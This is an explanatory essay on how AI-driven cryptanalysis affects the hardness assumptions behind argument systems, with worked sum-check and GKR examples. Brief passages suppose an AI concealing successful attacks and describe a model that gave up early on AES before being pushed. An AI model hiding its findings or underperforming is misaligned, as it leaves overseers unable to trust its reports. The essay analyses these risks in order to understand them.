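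It does weaken the evidence for other hardness conjectures. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old note on why theorists believed several of them. The first reason it lists is that many people had tried and failed to find fast algorithms. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) said that nobody could be sure of strong assumptions like the Unique Games Conjecture and a stronger version of the exponential-time hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, both the stronger hypothesis and the original have turned out to be false, while Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the Unique Games Conjecture among the statements that OpenAI's model proved.

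The other result is evidence that hard problems exist. VP and VNP are the counterparts of P and NP for computations that only add and multiply. The determinant of an *n* × *n* matrix is easy to compute this way. The permanent has the same formula with every minus sign turned into a plus, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that it is not easy to compute. Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that in August 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the permanent needs on the order of *n*² log log *n* operations, which slightly improved a bound that had stood for decades. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of the full conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, along with a computer-checked version. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)), which grows faster than any polynomial but is still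 far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method takes.

Neither proof makes any hash function safer, because both are about computing one polynomial exactly using only addition and multiplication, and a cheating prover isn't restricted in this way. Aaronson lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, and the new proofs led him to raise it to 96%. He has no idea whether a proof of P ≠ NP will follow tomorrow or in a year. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) advises readers not to expect one from AI soon. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not rule out Heuristica or Pessiland.

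### How failed attacks build confidence

Without proofs, cryptographers rely on the record of failed attacks. A small calculation with made-up numbers gives an idea of how much the record is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption is false, meaning that a practical attack exists, and that each serious research effort finds an existing attack half the time. After *k* independent efforts have failed, Bayes' rule gives

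> probability that the assumption is false = (0.1 × 0.5^k) / (0.1 × 0.5^k + 0.9).

One failure reduces the 10% to about 5%, and five reduce it to about 0.35%, but only if the efforts are independent. If all five teams learned the same techniques and would miss the same attacks, their failures count as one, and the probability stays at about 5%.

The case of SIKE suggests that shared blind spots can last for a decade. SIKE was designed to let two computers agree on a secret key that an attacker with a quantum computer couldn't learn. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying scheme in 2011. The secret is a path between two elliptic curves, and recovering the path from its two ends appeared hard. To make the two sides' calculations match, each party also had to publish where its secret path sends certain points. Researchers knew that these points might help an attacker, and in 2017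 Christophe Petit used them against some unusual variants. No known attack broke the standard version, and in early July 2022 NIST kept SIKE as a candidate for further study in its competition for new encryption standards.

At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered keys for the smallest official parameters in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Those parameters were meant to be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key. The attack guesses the path step by step and uses the published points to glue two curves into a two-dimensional surface. If the guess is right, the surface splits in a way Ernst Kani described in a 1997 theorem. The theorem was already fourteen years old when Jao and De Feo proposed their scheme, but few people studying such schemes used the part of geometry it came from.

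So for eleven years an efficient attack on SIKE existed but, as far as anyone can tell, nobody knew one. The decisive step was to connect a cryptographic problem with an old theorem from another field, and a model trained on much of the mathematical literature might be good at making such connections.

Hash functions may be less exposed to surprises of this kind. Cook quotes Ian Cassels's description of cryptography as a mixture of mathematics and muddle, in which, without the muddle, the mathematics can be used against you. Hash functions such as SHA-256 are mostly muddle, whereas elliptic curves and lattices have a great deal of structure that an attacker could exploit with a new theorem. This is a reason to prefer arguments that rely only on hashing, but it doesn't guarantee their security. Cryptanalysts found practical collisions in MD5 and SHA-1 after both had been in use for years.

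AI can also help show that an assumption is sound, if its blind spots differ from those of human researchers. Suppose, in the calculation above, that a fifth of the possible attacks lie where no human team would look. Then the probability that the assumption is false never drops below about 2.2%, however many human teams fail. If an AI that would find half of these hidden attacks also fails, the probability drops to about 1.1%. Anthropic, whose model found new attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and the AES cipher in 2026, describes such work as stress-testing algorithms to build trust. However, the calculation assumes that the AI reports what it finds. A model that conceals its successes will report failure whether or not an attack exists, so its report is no evidence and the probability stays at about 2.2%.

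### The first to learn that the assumption is false

An AI prover is one more efficient algorithm, so if the hardness assumption is true, there is no usable attack for it to find, however good it is at mathematics.

If the assumption is false, the theorem about the protocol remains correct but no longer limits what any prover can do. The verifier is then safe only while the prover doesn't know the attack, and a prover that searches well may be the first to find it. Increasing the security parameter is the standard defence against a prover with more computing power, but it may do little against one that knows a shortcut. Castryck and Decru's program broke SIKE's largest parameters, which its designers intended for the highest level of security, in less than a day.

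## What AI has found in the mathematics behind the assumptions

In the second half of 2026, AI companies began to report what their models found when searching the mathematics of cryptography for weaknesses. The published attacks either target schemes that nobody uses yet or weakened versions of real ones, or require far too much computation to carry out. Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that unpublished attacks also exist. These may be more serious, and some cryptographers suspect that they affect the elliptic curves that many SNARKs rely on.

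### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST called for new schemes of this kind in 2022. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a much better attack on it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours, including checking the result, and cost roughly $100,000.

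The scheme uses a *lattice*, a regular grid of points, here with hundreds of dimensions. In simplified terms, the public key describes a rotated copy of a plain grid, and anyone who can work out the rotation has the secret key. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a symmetry of the grid, beyond the obvious ones, would help an attacker, but they left open whether anyone could do this for HAWK's grid. The model found such a symmetry and used it to speed up the search for the key.

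The attack cuts the effective length of HAWK's keys in half. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover the key falls from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the old level of security, so HAWK could still be used securely, unlike SIKE, but the larger keys would take away much of what made it attractive. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July.

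As with SIKE, the theorem that made the attack possible was already in the literature. This time, though, the researcher running the search was not an expert on lattices. They had a background in theoretical computer science and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another made it work. Two years of expert review are weaker evidence for a young assumption than they seemed, and a search like this is cheap enough to repeat on many other schemes.

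### Ciphers and hash functions

The other main result from July concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles its input by repeating a round of operations, ten times in the version with 128-bit keys. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to see how close their attacks come to breaking the full cipher. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800.

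Attacks of this type look up values in a large stored table of intermediate results. One stage of the earlier attack had to try 256 possible values of an unknown quantity at each lookup. The model devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The attack still requires someone to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice under one key, which is impossible in practice, and it doesn't work on the full ten rounds.

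Anthropic also reports attacks that can be run in practice. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, needed about 2^86 steps, while the model's attack takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another cipher.

These results matter for argument systems because most hash functions also consist of many simple rounds. Such designs have little structure for a new theorem to exploit, but AI can evidently make progress on them anyway, though so far it has stopped well short of the full number of rounds. Anthropic mentions improvements of less than a factor of ten to existing attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon. SHA-1 was already broken. Poseidon is more relevant because it was designed for proof systems. It works with elements of a finite field rather than with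 bits, so it takes much less computation to prove that a hash was computed correctly. It is also younger than SHA-256 and has more algebraic structure. A factor of ten is little more than three bits of security, so this is a reason to keep watching Poseidon rather than to abandon it.

The history of the AES attack shows that a failed AI search can be weak evidence of security. In the first runs, the model found nothing and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher. The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible" and therefore don't try. The model then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. The researcher next asked it to attack seven rounds and sent three more messages, mainly telling it not to settle for something easier. It found the key idea within three days. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, Anthropic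 could have recorded them as evidence that AES resists AI. An AI that reports failure may be concealing a success or may have given up early, and readers can't tell either case from an honest and thorough failure by the report alone.

Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to confirm because they could run it. A collision in a full hash function would be even easier to check, but an attack that only reduces the work of finding one from 2^128 to 2^110 steps would be as hard to check as the AES attack.

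### LatticesMartin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumours in November that an AI model had secretly broken widely used encryption. They included false claims on social media about RSA, an older public-key system that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers containing results by an internal research version of Claude, with proofs that a computer had checked in the language Lean. One paper gives a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are NIST's main post-quantum standards for agreeing on keys and for signatures. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

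The standards use *module lattices*, whose repeating algebraic pattern keeps keys short and calculations fast. Schemes built on unstructured lattices, which lack this pattern, are less efficient but may give an attacker less to exploit. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers who saw the results early, explains that the new attack exploits the pattern in module lattices. The attack solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of learning with errors, in quasi-polynomial time on a quantum computer.

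Quasi-polynomial means roughly 2^((log *n*)^c) steps for some constant *c*, where *n* measures the size of the problem. If *c* is greater than 1, this grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n. If, for illustration, *c* is 3 and logarithms are base 2, doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the exponent by a third, because (11/10)^3 is about 1.33. The same change would double the exponent for an attack that takes 2^(0.2n) steps. This is why the reviewers emphasise how security scales. If designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, they would gain much less protection against quantum attackers than previously believed.

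The attack is impractical at the sizes in use. Martin reports that the reviewers estimated it would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the lowest security levels. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, and Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, also concludes that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography.

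The attack refutes the belief that these problems take close to exponential time, which designers rely on when they choose parameters. It doesn't refute the usual asymptotic assumption, which is weaker and rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. The reviewers expect others to improve the attack soon, but they regard it as an open question whether any improvement will make a real system easier to break.

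Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for them. This helps the theorem that Kilian's protocol is sound against quantum provers, because the theorem can rest on the unstructured form of learning with errors.

### The weaknesses that nobody has published

On 2 December, the NSA (2026) called on the owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems to upgrade immediately. It cited AI companies' discoveries about "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not name the systems in its press release. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a joint statement in which the NSA and two other US agencies said the threat was not immediate and widespread. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a news report in which British officials confirm a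 previously undisclosed discovery and say they see no immediate threat.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

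None of these official statements names elliptic curves as the target; that idea comes from close readings of the NSA's more detailed advisory. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them, and "256-bit" refers to the size of the numbers involved. The NSA tells operators to inventory their cryptography and to look particularly for algorithms outside its approved lists. Its examples include the signature scheme EdDSA, "pairing-based cryptography", and elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521.

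RSA is not among the examples, and the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as stopgaps. Valsorda also notes that the agency now permits a hybrid of ML-KEM and an older curve, which it previously advised against. This change suggests that it is in a hurry. He thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would hardly be an urgent threat without a large advance in quantum hardware. The attack may be barely practical, and only a few organisations could afford to run it.

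Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list "with less confidence". The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect those choices with or without a new attack. He guesses that the agency knows how slowly governments replace equipment and expects AI to turn up more surprises. The advisory's contents also fit this guess. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that the advisory's six steps would take months or years, and that some can't begin until others are finished.

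Other readers disagree about RSA. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin accepts Valsorda's reading on elliptic curves and infers from the continued approval of RSA that AI has made no progress on factoring. But in a post that Tsai quotes, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that the warning covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Prince said he had been briefed, so his advice carries some weight. But large quantum computers would break both RSA and elliptic curves, so he might have given the same advice whichever one the discovery concerned.

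Hurst is right that the list is weak evidence, because the NSA introduces its examples as algorithms it has not approved, and 256-bit curves and pairings would belong there even if nobody had found a weakness in them. The later statement by Anthropic and OpenAI allows a firmer inference, though a less specific one. The companies' remedy is to replace today's public-key cryptography with standards that rest on different mathematics. This would not fix a flaw in an ordinary cipher such as AES, so the weaknesses presumably concern factoring, discrete logarithms or both. Argument systems rarely use factoring, but a large share of them depend on discrete logarithms.

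The phrase "have always existed" fits Rogaway's distinction between attacks that exist and attacks that someone knows. Proofs sent before the discoveries still count as evidence, but an outsider can't tell which proofs those are because the companies are withholding the dates. The models that found the weaknesses are also the kind of AI prover that a verifier might want to check.

### What a prover can do with one discrete logarithm

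A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them. Combining an element *g* with itself *x* times gives an element written g^x. The *discrete logarithm problem* is to find *x* from only *g* and g^x. In an elliptic-curve group, the elements are points on the curve. On a good 256-bit curve, the best published method for finding *x* takes about 2^128 operations.

Many SNARKs rely on this problem through KZG commitments, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg introduced in 2010. The prover encodes its data as a polynomial *p*, commits to it, and later proves the value of *p* at a point *z* that the verifier chooses. The commitment serves the same purpose as the hash tree in Kilian's protocol, but the commitment and each proof are single group elements.

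1. In a one-time setup, someone picks a secret number τ, publishes g^τ, g^(τ²), g^(τ³) and so on, and destroys τ.
2. To commit to *p*, the prover combines the published elements into C = g^(p(τ)). It can do this without knowing τ.
3. To show that p(z) = y, the prover divides the polynomial p(X) − y by X − z. The division leaves no remainder exactly when p(z) = y. The prover calls the quotient q(X) and sends π = g^(q(τ)).
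4. The verifier checks that q(τ) · (τ − z) = p(τ) − y. It knows none of these numbers, but a *pairing*, a special function on certain curves, lets it check one multiplication between hidden exponents.

If *y* is the wrong value, the polynomial division leaves a remainder, and the prover has no quotient from which to build π. A prover that knows τ can instead divide the number p(τ) − y by the number τ − z, which in this setting is possible whenever τ − z is not zero. It can therefore open its commitment to any value. Since g^τ is public, recovering τ takes a single discrete logarithm.

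Other systems have similar weak points. Groth16, a SNARK from 2016 with very short proofs, also has a setup with secret numbers, and anyone who learns them can produce a proof of any statement that the verifier will accept. Bulletproofs, which need no secret setup or pairing, use commitments of the form g^m · h^r, where *m* is the hidden value, *r* is random, and *g* and *h* are fixed public elements. A prover that knows the discrete logarithm of *h* with respect to *g* can change *m* after committing by choosing an *r* that compensates.

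A discrete-logarithm attack may be more useful to a cheating prover than to an eavesdropper. Someone who wants to read encrypted internet traffic normally has to attack a new key for each connection. In an argument system, everyone uses the same public parameters for years. A prover can solve the problem once and then forge as many proofs as it likes with almost no further work, so even a barely practical attack could be worth running. Precautions during setup don't prevent this. Ethereum's ceremony for KZG commitments, which ended in 2023, collected more than 140,000 contributions so that τ would stay secret if a single participant was honest, but an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can recover τ from the public parameters.

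The forgeries would also be hard to notice. Groth16 is zero-knowledge, so its proofs reveal only that the statement is true. Cryptographers prove this by showing that someone who knows the setup's secret numbers can create proofs with the same distribution as honest ones, without knowing why the statement is true. With those numbers, a cheating prover can use the same procedure on false statements, and nothing in the resulting proof would show that it was forged.

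### Argument systems by assumption

The table sorts argument systems by the problem that a cheating prover would have to solve.

| Soundness depends on | Examples | AI findings up to 5 December 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithms on pairing-friendly curves | Groth16, systems with KZG commitments | Unpublished weaknesses with an unnamed target; pairings are on the NSA's inventory list | In doubt, with no confirmed break; unsafe against large quantum computers |
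| Discrete logarithms on other curves | Bulletproofs, Halo 2 | The same unpublished weaknesses; Valsorda suspects 256-bit curves | The same |
| Standard hash functions (SHA-256, SHA-3) | STARKs and other hash-based systems | A gain of less than tenfold against the older SHA-1 | No known loss |
| Hash functions made for proof systems | Systems that use Poseidon | A gain of less than tenfold against Poseidon | Little change, but a shorter record of scrutiny |
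| Module lattices | LaBRADOR, Greyhound | A quantum attack that costs far more than 2^1000 operations; no classical gain | No practical loss, but less long-term confidence |
| Unstructured lattices | The quantum-secure version of Kilian's protocol | No better attack, and some supporting theorems | Slightly more confidence |

Valsorda's suspicion would cover most of the pairing-based systems in use. He notes that pairing-based cryptography mostly uses groups whose size is a number of about 256 bits. The popular curve BLS12-381, despite its name, has a 255-bit group size. A pairing also gives an attacker a second target, since it carries discrete logarithms from the curve into a finite field, where different methods apply.

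Anthropic and OpenAI state that their findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. This gives some indirect reassurance about hash functions, because the standards include SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that uses only hashing. The reassurance is weaker for hash-based argument systems because they usually need full collision resistance, which SLH-DSA doesn't.

The module-lattice systems in the table are newer and mostly experimental. They tend to rely on the short integer solution problem, a problem related to learning with errors in which the attacker looks for a small combination of given vectors that adds up to zero. Their designers will have to work out how far the new quantum attack applies to the versions of the problem they use.

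### Wrapping one proof in another

Many deployed systems combine two of these assumptions. A hash-based proof can be hundreds of kilobytes long, which makes it expensive to store and check on a blockchain, whereas a Groth16 proof is a few hundred bytes at most. RISC Zero and Succinct have therefore offered zkVMs that can wrap the long proof in a short one. The prover first makes a hash-based proof that the program ran correctly. It then makes a Groth16 proof that it knows a hash-based proof the inner verifier would accept, and sends only the Groth16 proof.

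The words "I know" are essential, because the mere existence of an acceptable hash-based proof would tell the verifier nothing. If the wrapper is an argument of knowledge, then

> soundness error of the whole ≤ error of the wrapper + error of the inner proof.

A prover that can forge the wrapper proof never has to make an inner proof. If discrete logarithms on the wrapper's curve are easy to compute, the system is unsound even if the hash function is perfect. Users who chose a zkVM because it relies only on hashing should check whether their verifier receives a wrapped proof.

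Requiring two separate proofs has the opposite effect. If the verifier accepts a statement only with both a pairing-based proof and a hash-based proof, a false statement has to pass both checks, so soundness holds as long as one of the two assumptions does. The reviewers of the lattice papers encourage such hybrids for encryption and signatures. In argument systems, a hybrid gives up the short proof that was the reason for wrapping, and it helps only if both proofs are about exactly the same statement.

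During a migration, a verifier that adds support for hash-based proofs gains no protection until it stops accepting pairing-based ones, because an attacker can still submit a forged pairing-based proof. Hurst describes the same problem for the certificates that identify websites. Adding a new root of trust prepares users for the change, but someone who can forge certificates under the old root can still deceive them as long as their software trusts that root.

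### Whether more scrutiny helps

Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to invent interactive proofs in the 1980s, welcomes the new attacks. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in cryptography should come from how well it withstands rigorous scrutiny and adapts to new discoveries. AI adds to the scrutiny, and designers should choose parameters that leave room for AI-driven improvements in attacks. She supports private disclosure when a discovery threatens a deployed system, but opposes slowing the research itself, since adversaries would not slow down too. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. Such software generally relies on structured lattices, so she has a commercial interest in people staying calm about them, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

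HAWK is a good example of her point. The attack was found before anyone had deployed the scheme, its designers got the details in advance, and those details are now public. Valsorda makes a similar point about the lattice papers, which he takes as a sign that AI companies are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and have found nothing better than a purely theoretical attack.

Unpublished discoveries help users less. Groth16 users have been told to hurry, but not whether the curve they rely on is affected or what resources an attack would require. The companies and their models have this information, so for now scrutiny has left these users less informed than some possible provers. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to prevent their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may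 work, but a verifier that depends on them is trusting the company to control the prover, and computational soundness was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

Goldwasser also hopes that AI will reveal fundamental limits on what it takes to break a cryptosystem. A complete proof that a hash family is collision-resistant is probably a long way off, because it would also settle P versus NP. Theorems that connect one problem to another are more realistic. In lattice cryptography, such a theorem typically shows that anyone who can break random instances of a problem can also solve the hardest instances of a problem that mathematicians have studied for longer. This means the designers didn't pick an unusually easy version, although the older problem may still turn out to be easy.

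## Soundness against a prover of unlimited power

Statistically sound proof systems need no hardness assumption, so an AI that secretly knows how to compute discrete logarithms or find hash collisions has no better chance of cheating than one that doesn't. The best-known examples build on the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992. It relies on the theorem that a nonzero polynomial of degree *d* in one variable has at most *d* roots.

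### Sum-check on a small example

In sum-check, the prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial over all inputs made up of zeros and ones. With 30 variables there are about a billion such inputs, and the verifier can evaluate the polynomial only once. All arithmetic is done in a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The integers modulo 7 are a small example, in which 3 + 5 = 1.

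MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) use the polynomial f(x, y) = x + y modulo 7. Its values at the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 4. Suppose a cheating prover claims 5.

In round 1, the verifier asks for the polynomial in *x* that remains after summing over *y*. The correct answer is g(X) = f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = 2X + 1. But the verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum, 5, and g(0) + g(1) = 4. The prover therefore has to send a different polynomial, such as s(X) = 6X + 3, which passes because s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 2 = 5.

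The verifier picks a random point *r* from the seven numbers in the field. The new claim is that f(r, 0) + f(r, 1) equals s(r). This is true only if s(r) = g(r), so *r* must be a root of s(X) − g(X) = 4X + 2. The only root is 3. If the verifier picks 3, the new claim is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) is 5, when it is really 4.

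**Round 2.** Only *y* is left, and the correct polynomial is f(5, Y) = Y + 5. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the prover again has to send a different polynomial, such as t(Y) = 3Y + 1. The verifier picks a second random point *u*, computes f(5, u) itself and compares it with t(u). The difference t(Y) − f(5, Y) is 2Y + 3, whose only root is 2, so the verifier rejects unless *u* is 2.

The prover succeeds with probability 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/7 = 13/49, or about 27%. Unlimited computing power might help the prover decide which point will be the root, but it doesn't improve this probability, because the prover has to commit to its polynomial before the verifier picks the point.

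### The error bound

The same argument works for *v* variables and a polynomial of degree at most *d* in each. In every round, a false claim becomes true only if the verifier's random point is one of at most *d* roots. There are *v* rounds, so

> soundness error ≤ vd/|F|,

where |F| is the number of elements in the field. In the small example this gives 2/7, slightly more than the exact 13/49, because it adds up the chances for each round without allowing for overlap. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) refines the bound in this way.

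In practice, the field has far more than seven elements. With 30 variables, degree 3 and a field of 2^128 elements, the bound is 90/2^128, or about 2^−121.5. The prover sends 30 polynomials with four coefficients each, less than 2 kilobytes in total, for a sum of a billion terms.

A prover can try again only if the verifier takes part each time. Even if the verifier allowed a million attempts per second for a hundred years, its chance of ever being fooled would be only about 2^−70.

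These numbers do not depend on any problem being hard to solve, so they would be the same if someone proved that P = NP or built a large quantum computer.

### Checking a computation layer by layer

The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (GKR) uses sum-check, which checks the sum of a polynomial's values, to verify ordinary computations. It treats a computation as a layered circuit, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below.

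MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) begins with a simpler idea that fails. The verifier asks the prover for the two values that went into the output gate. If the output is wrong but consistent with them, at least one of them must be wrong too. The verifier picks one at random, asks for the values that went into it, and repeats this down to the input, which it knows. It is certain to catch a lie only if it picks a wrong value in every layer. For 20 layers, the chance of that can be as low as 2^−20, or about one in a million.

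GKR avoids this guessing by having the verifier ask questions that depend on every gate in a layer. The protocol labels each gate with a string of zeros and ones. Exactly one polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable takes each gate's value at that gate's label. If the gates labelled 0 and 1 have the values 3 and 5 modulo 7, the polynomial is 3 + 2X. If a prover reports 3 and 6 instead, the polynomial becomes 3 + 3X, which agrees with the true one only at X = 0. In a large field, a single wrong gate changes the polynomial's value at almost every point.

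*The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation* (Thaler, 2017) describes the procedure using a polynomial W_i for each layer *i*, where layer 0 contains the output.

1. The prover announces the output, which the verifier turns into a claim about the value of W_0 at one point.
2. The value of W_i at any point *z* is a sum over all pairs of gates *b* and *c* in layer *i* + 1. Each term is add(z, b, c) · (W_{i+1}(b) + W_{i+1}(c)) + mult(z, b, c) · W_{i+1}(b) · W_{i+1}(c), where "add" and "mult" are polynomials that describe the wiring. The two parties run sum-check on this sum.
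3. For the final step of sum-check, the verifier needs the value of W_{i+1} at two random points, and the prover supplies both. To combine these into one claim, the prover also sends W_{i+1} restricted to the line through the two points. The verifier checks that this agrees with the two values and picks a random point on the line.
4. The parties repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach the input. The verifier knows the input, so it can evaluate the last polynomial itself.

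A lie about one layer thus forces the prover to lie about the next, unless it gets lucky. For a circuit with 20 layers above the input and 2^20 values in each (about 21 million gates), sum-check contributes at most 80 lucky points per layer, 2 for each of its 40 rounds, and the line adds at most 20 more. The total error is therefore at most about 2,000/|F|, or 2^−117 for a field of 2^128 elements. The prover sends about 45 kilobytes, using Thaler's count of three field elements per round plus those for the lines.

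Earlier protocols of this kind could require the honest prover to do exponentially more work than the computation. Goldwasser and colleagues made the prover's work polynomial in the size of the circuit, and later researchers brought it close to linear.

The main drawback is that the verifier's work grows with the number of layers. This isn't a problem for computations that many processors could do in parallel, since those have few layers. A program with a billion steps, each depending on the previous one, may need about a billion layers, and the verifier would save little work. The verifier also has to evaluate the wiring polynomials. Thaler reports that this is quick for most circuits with a repetitive structure. For an irregular circuit, the verifier can do this work in advance because the wiring doesn't depend on the input.

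In implementations, provers run faster with numbers of about 31 bits, but a field that small would make cheating easy. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) analyses a system that computes with 31-bit numbers but draws the verifier's challenges from an extension field with about 2^124 elements. Kim's bound on the probability that a cheating prover succeeds also covers gates that compute a cube. For 20 layers with 2^20 wires each, the bound is about 2^−112. If the challenges came from the small field, it would be about one in 660,000. AI systems drafted the proofs and code under Kim's direction, and the proof checker Isabelle has verified the central parts.

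### Challenges that nobody can predict

The guarantee depends on the verifier's random choices. If the prover in the small example knew that the first random point would be 6, it could send the constant polynomial 6. This would pass the first check, because 6 + 6 = 5 modulo 7. It also agrees with the correct polynomial at the point 6, so the false claim would be reduced to a true one. The bounds therefore assume that each challenge is random and independent of everything the prover has seen.

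A verifier for the 20-layer circuit needs about 13 kilobytes of random challenges. Computers usually produce such numbers with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. If the seed has 256 bits, the first two or three challenges normally determine it. A prover with unlimited computing power could find the seed, compute all later challenges and cheat in the next round. Soundness therefore depends again on a hardness assumption, that no efficient prover can predict the generator's output.

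This assumption is easier to accept than the discrete-logarithm assumption behind many SNARKs. The seed is secret and changes with every conversation, so the prover has to break the generator while the verifier waits, and can't reuse the result. The verifier can also avoid the assumption by taking all its challenges from physical noise, since it needs only 13 kilobytes.

The noise needn't be perfectly random. Suppose no value of the next challenge ever has a probability above 2^−100, given everything that came before. Each root then adds at most 2^−100 to the error, and the bound for the 30-variable example becomes 90 × 2^−100, or about 2^−93.5. This bound doesn't cover a prover that can read the verifier's memory, because that prover has access to the verifier beyond the protocol's messages.

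Because the challenges must be fresh, the proof convinces only the verifier who chose them. A transcript would not convince anyone else, since the prover and verifier could have agreed on the challenges beforehand. This rules out uses such as blockchains, where thousands of strangers check the same proof. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes this restriction but gives up the unconditional guarantee.

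### Why short proofs still need an assumption

GKR works well when the verifier already has the input, as the student with the genome data does. But many SNARKs prove statements for which the prover holds a long certificate that the verifier never sees. Kilian's protocol can replace a one-gigabyte certificate with kilobytes of messages. With GKR, the prover would have to send the whole gigabyte, although the verifier would still save most of the work of checking it.

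There are good reasons to think that no statistically sound protocol can do much better for all of NP. In 1998, Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad showed that if an interactive proof exchanges only *b* bits in total, a randomised algorithm can solve the same problem without a prover in roughly 2^(O(b)) steps. If *b* grew only as a power of log *n*, every problem in NP would have a randomised quasi-polynomial algorithm. No known algorithm for 3-SAT is nearly that fast, and the exponential-time hypothesis, which is unproven but widely believed, implies that no deterministic one can be.

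Goldreich, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson later found a limit that depends only on how many bits the prover sends. If the prover sends *b* bits, the false statements have their own constant-round interactive proofs, with complexity exponential only in *b*. For NP-complete problems, a very small *b* would give efficient ways to prove that a formula has no solution, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

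Short statistical proofs could still exist despite these results, but they would have consequences that hardly anyone expects. If P = NP, the limits disappear, but then the verifier can find certificates for NP statements without a prover.

### Asking people as few questions as possible

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues applied both kinds of soundness to AI oversight. In their model, an oracle represents human judgement or a large database and answers ℓ questions during the computation. The prover aims to convince a verifier who asks only a few of those questions.

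The restriction to special cases is unavoidable. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, consider an oracle whose answers are random and independent, so the verifier can't infer one from the others. They prove that for every running time *t*, there are *t*-step computations that no verifier can check if the number of questions it asks the oracle grows more slowly than *t*. Allowing interaction or requiring only computational soundness doesn't help, because the verifier lacks information rather than computing power.

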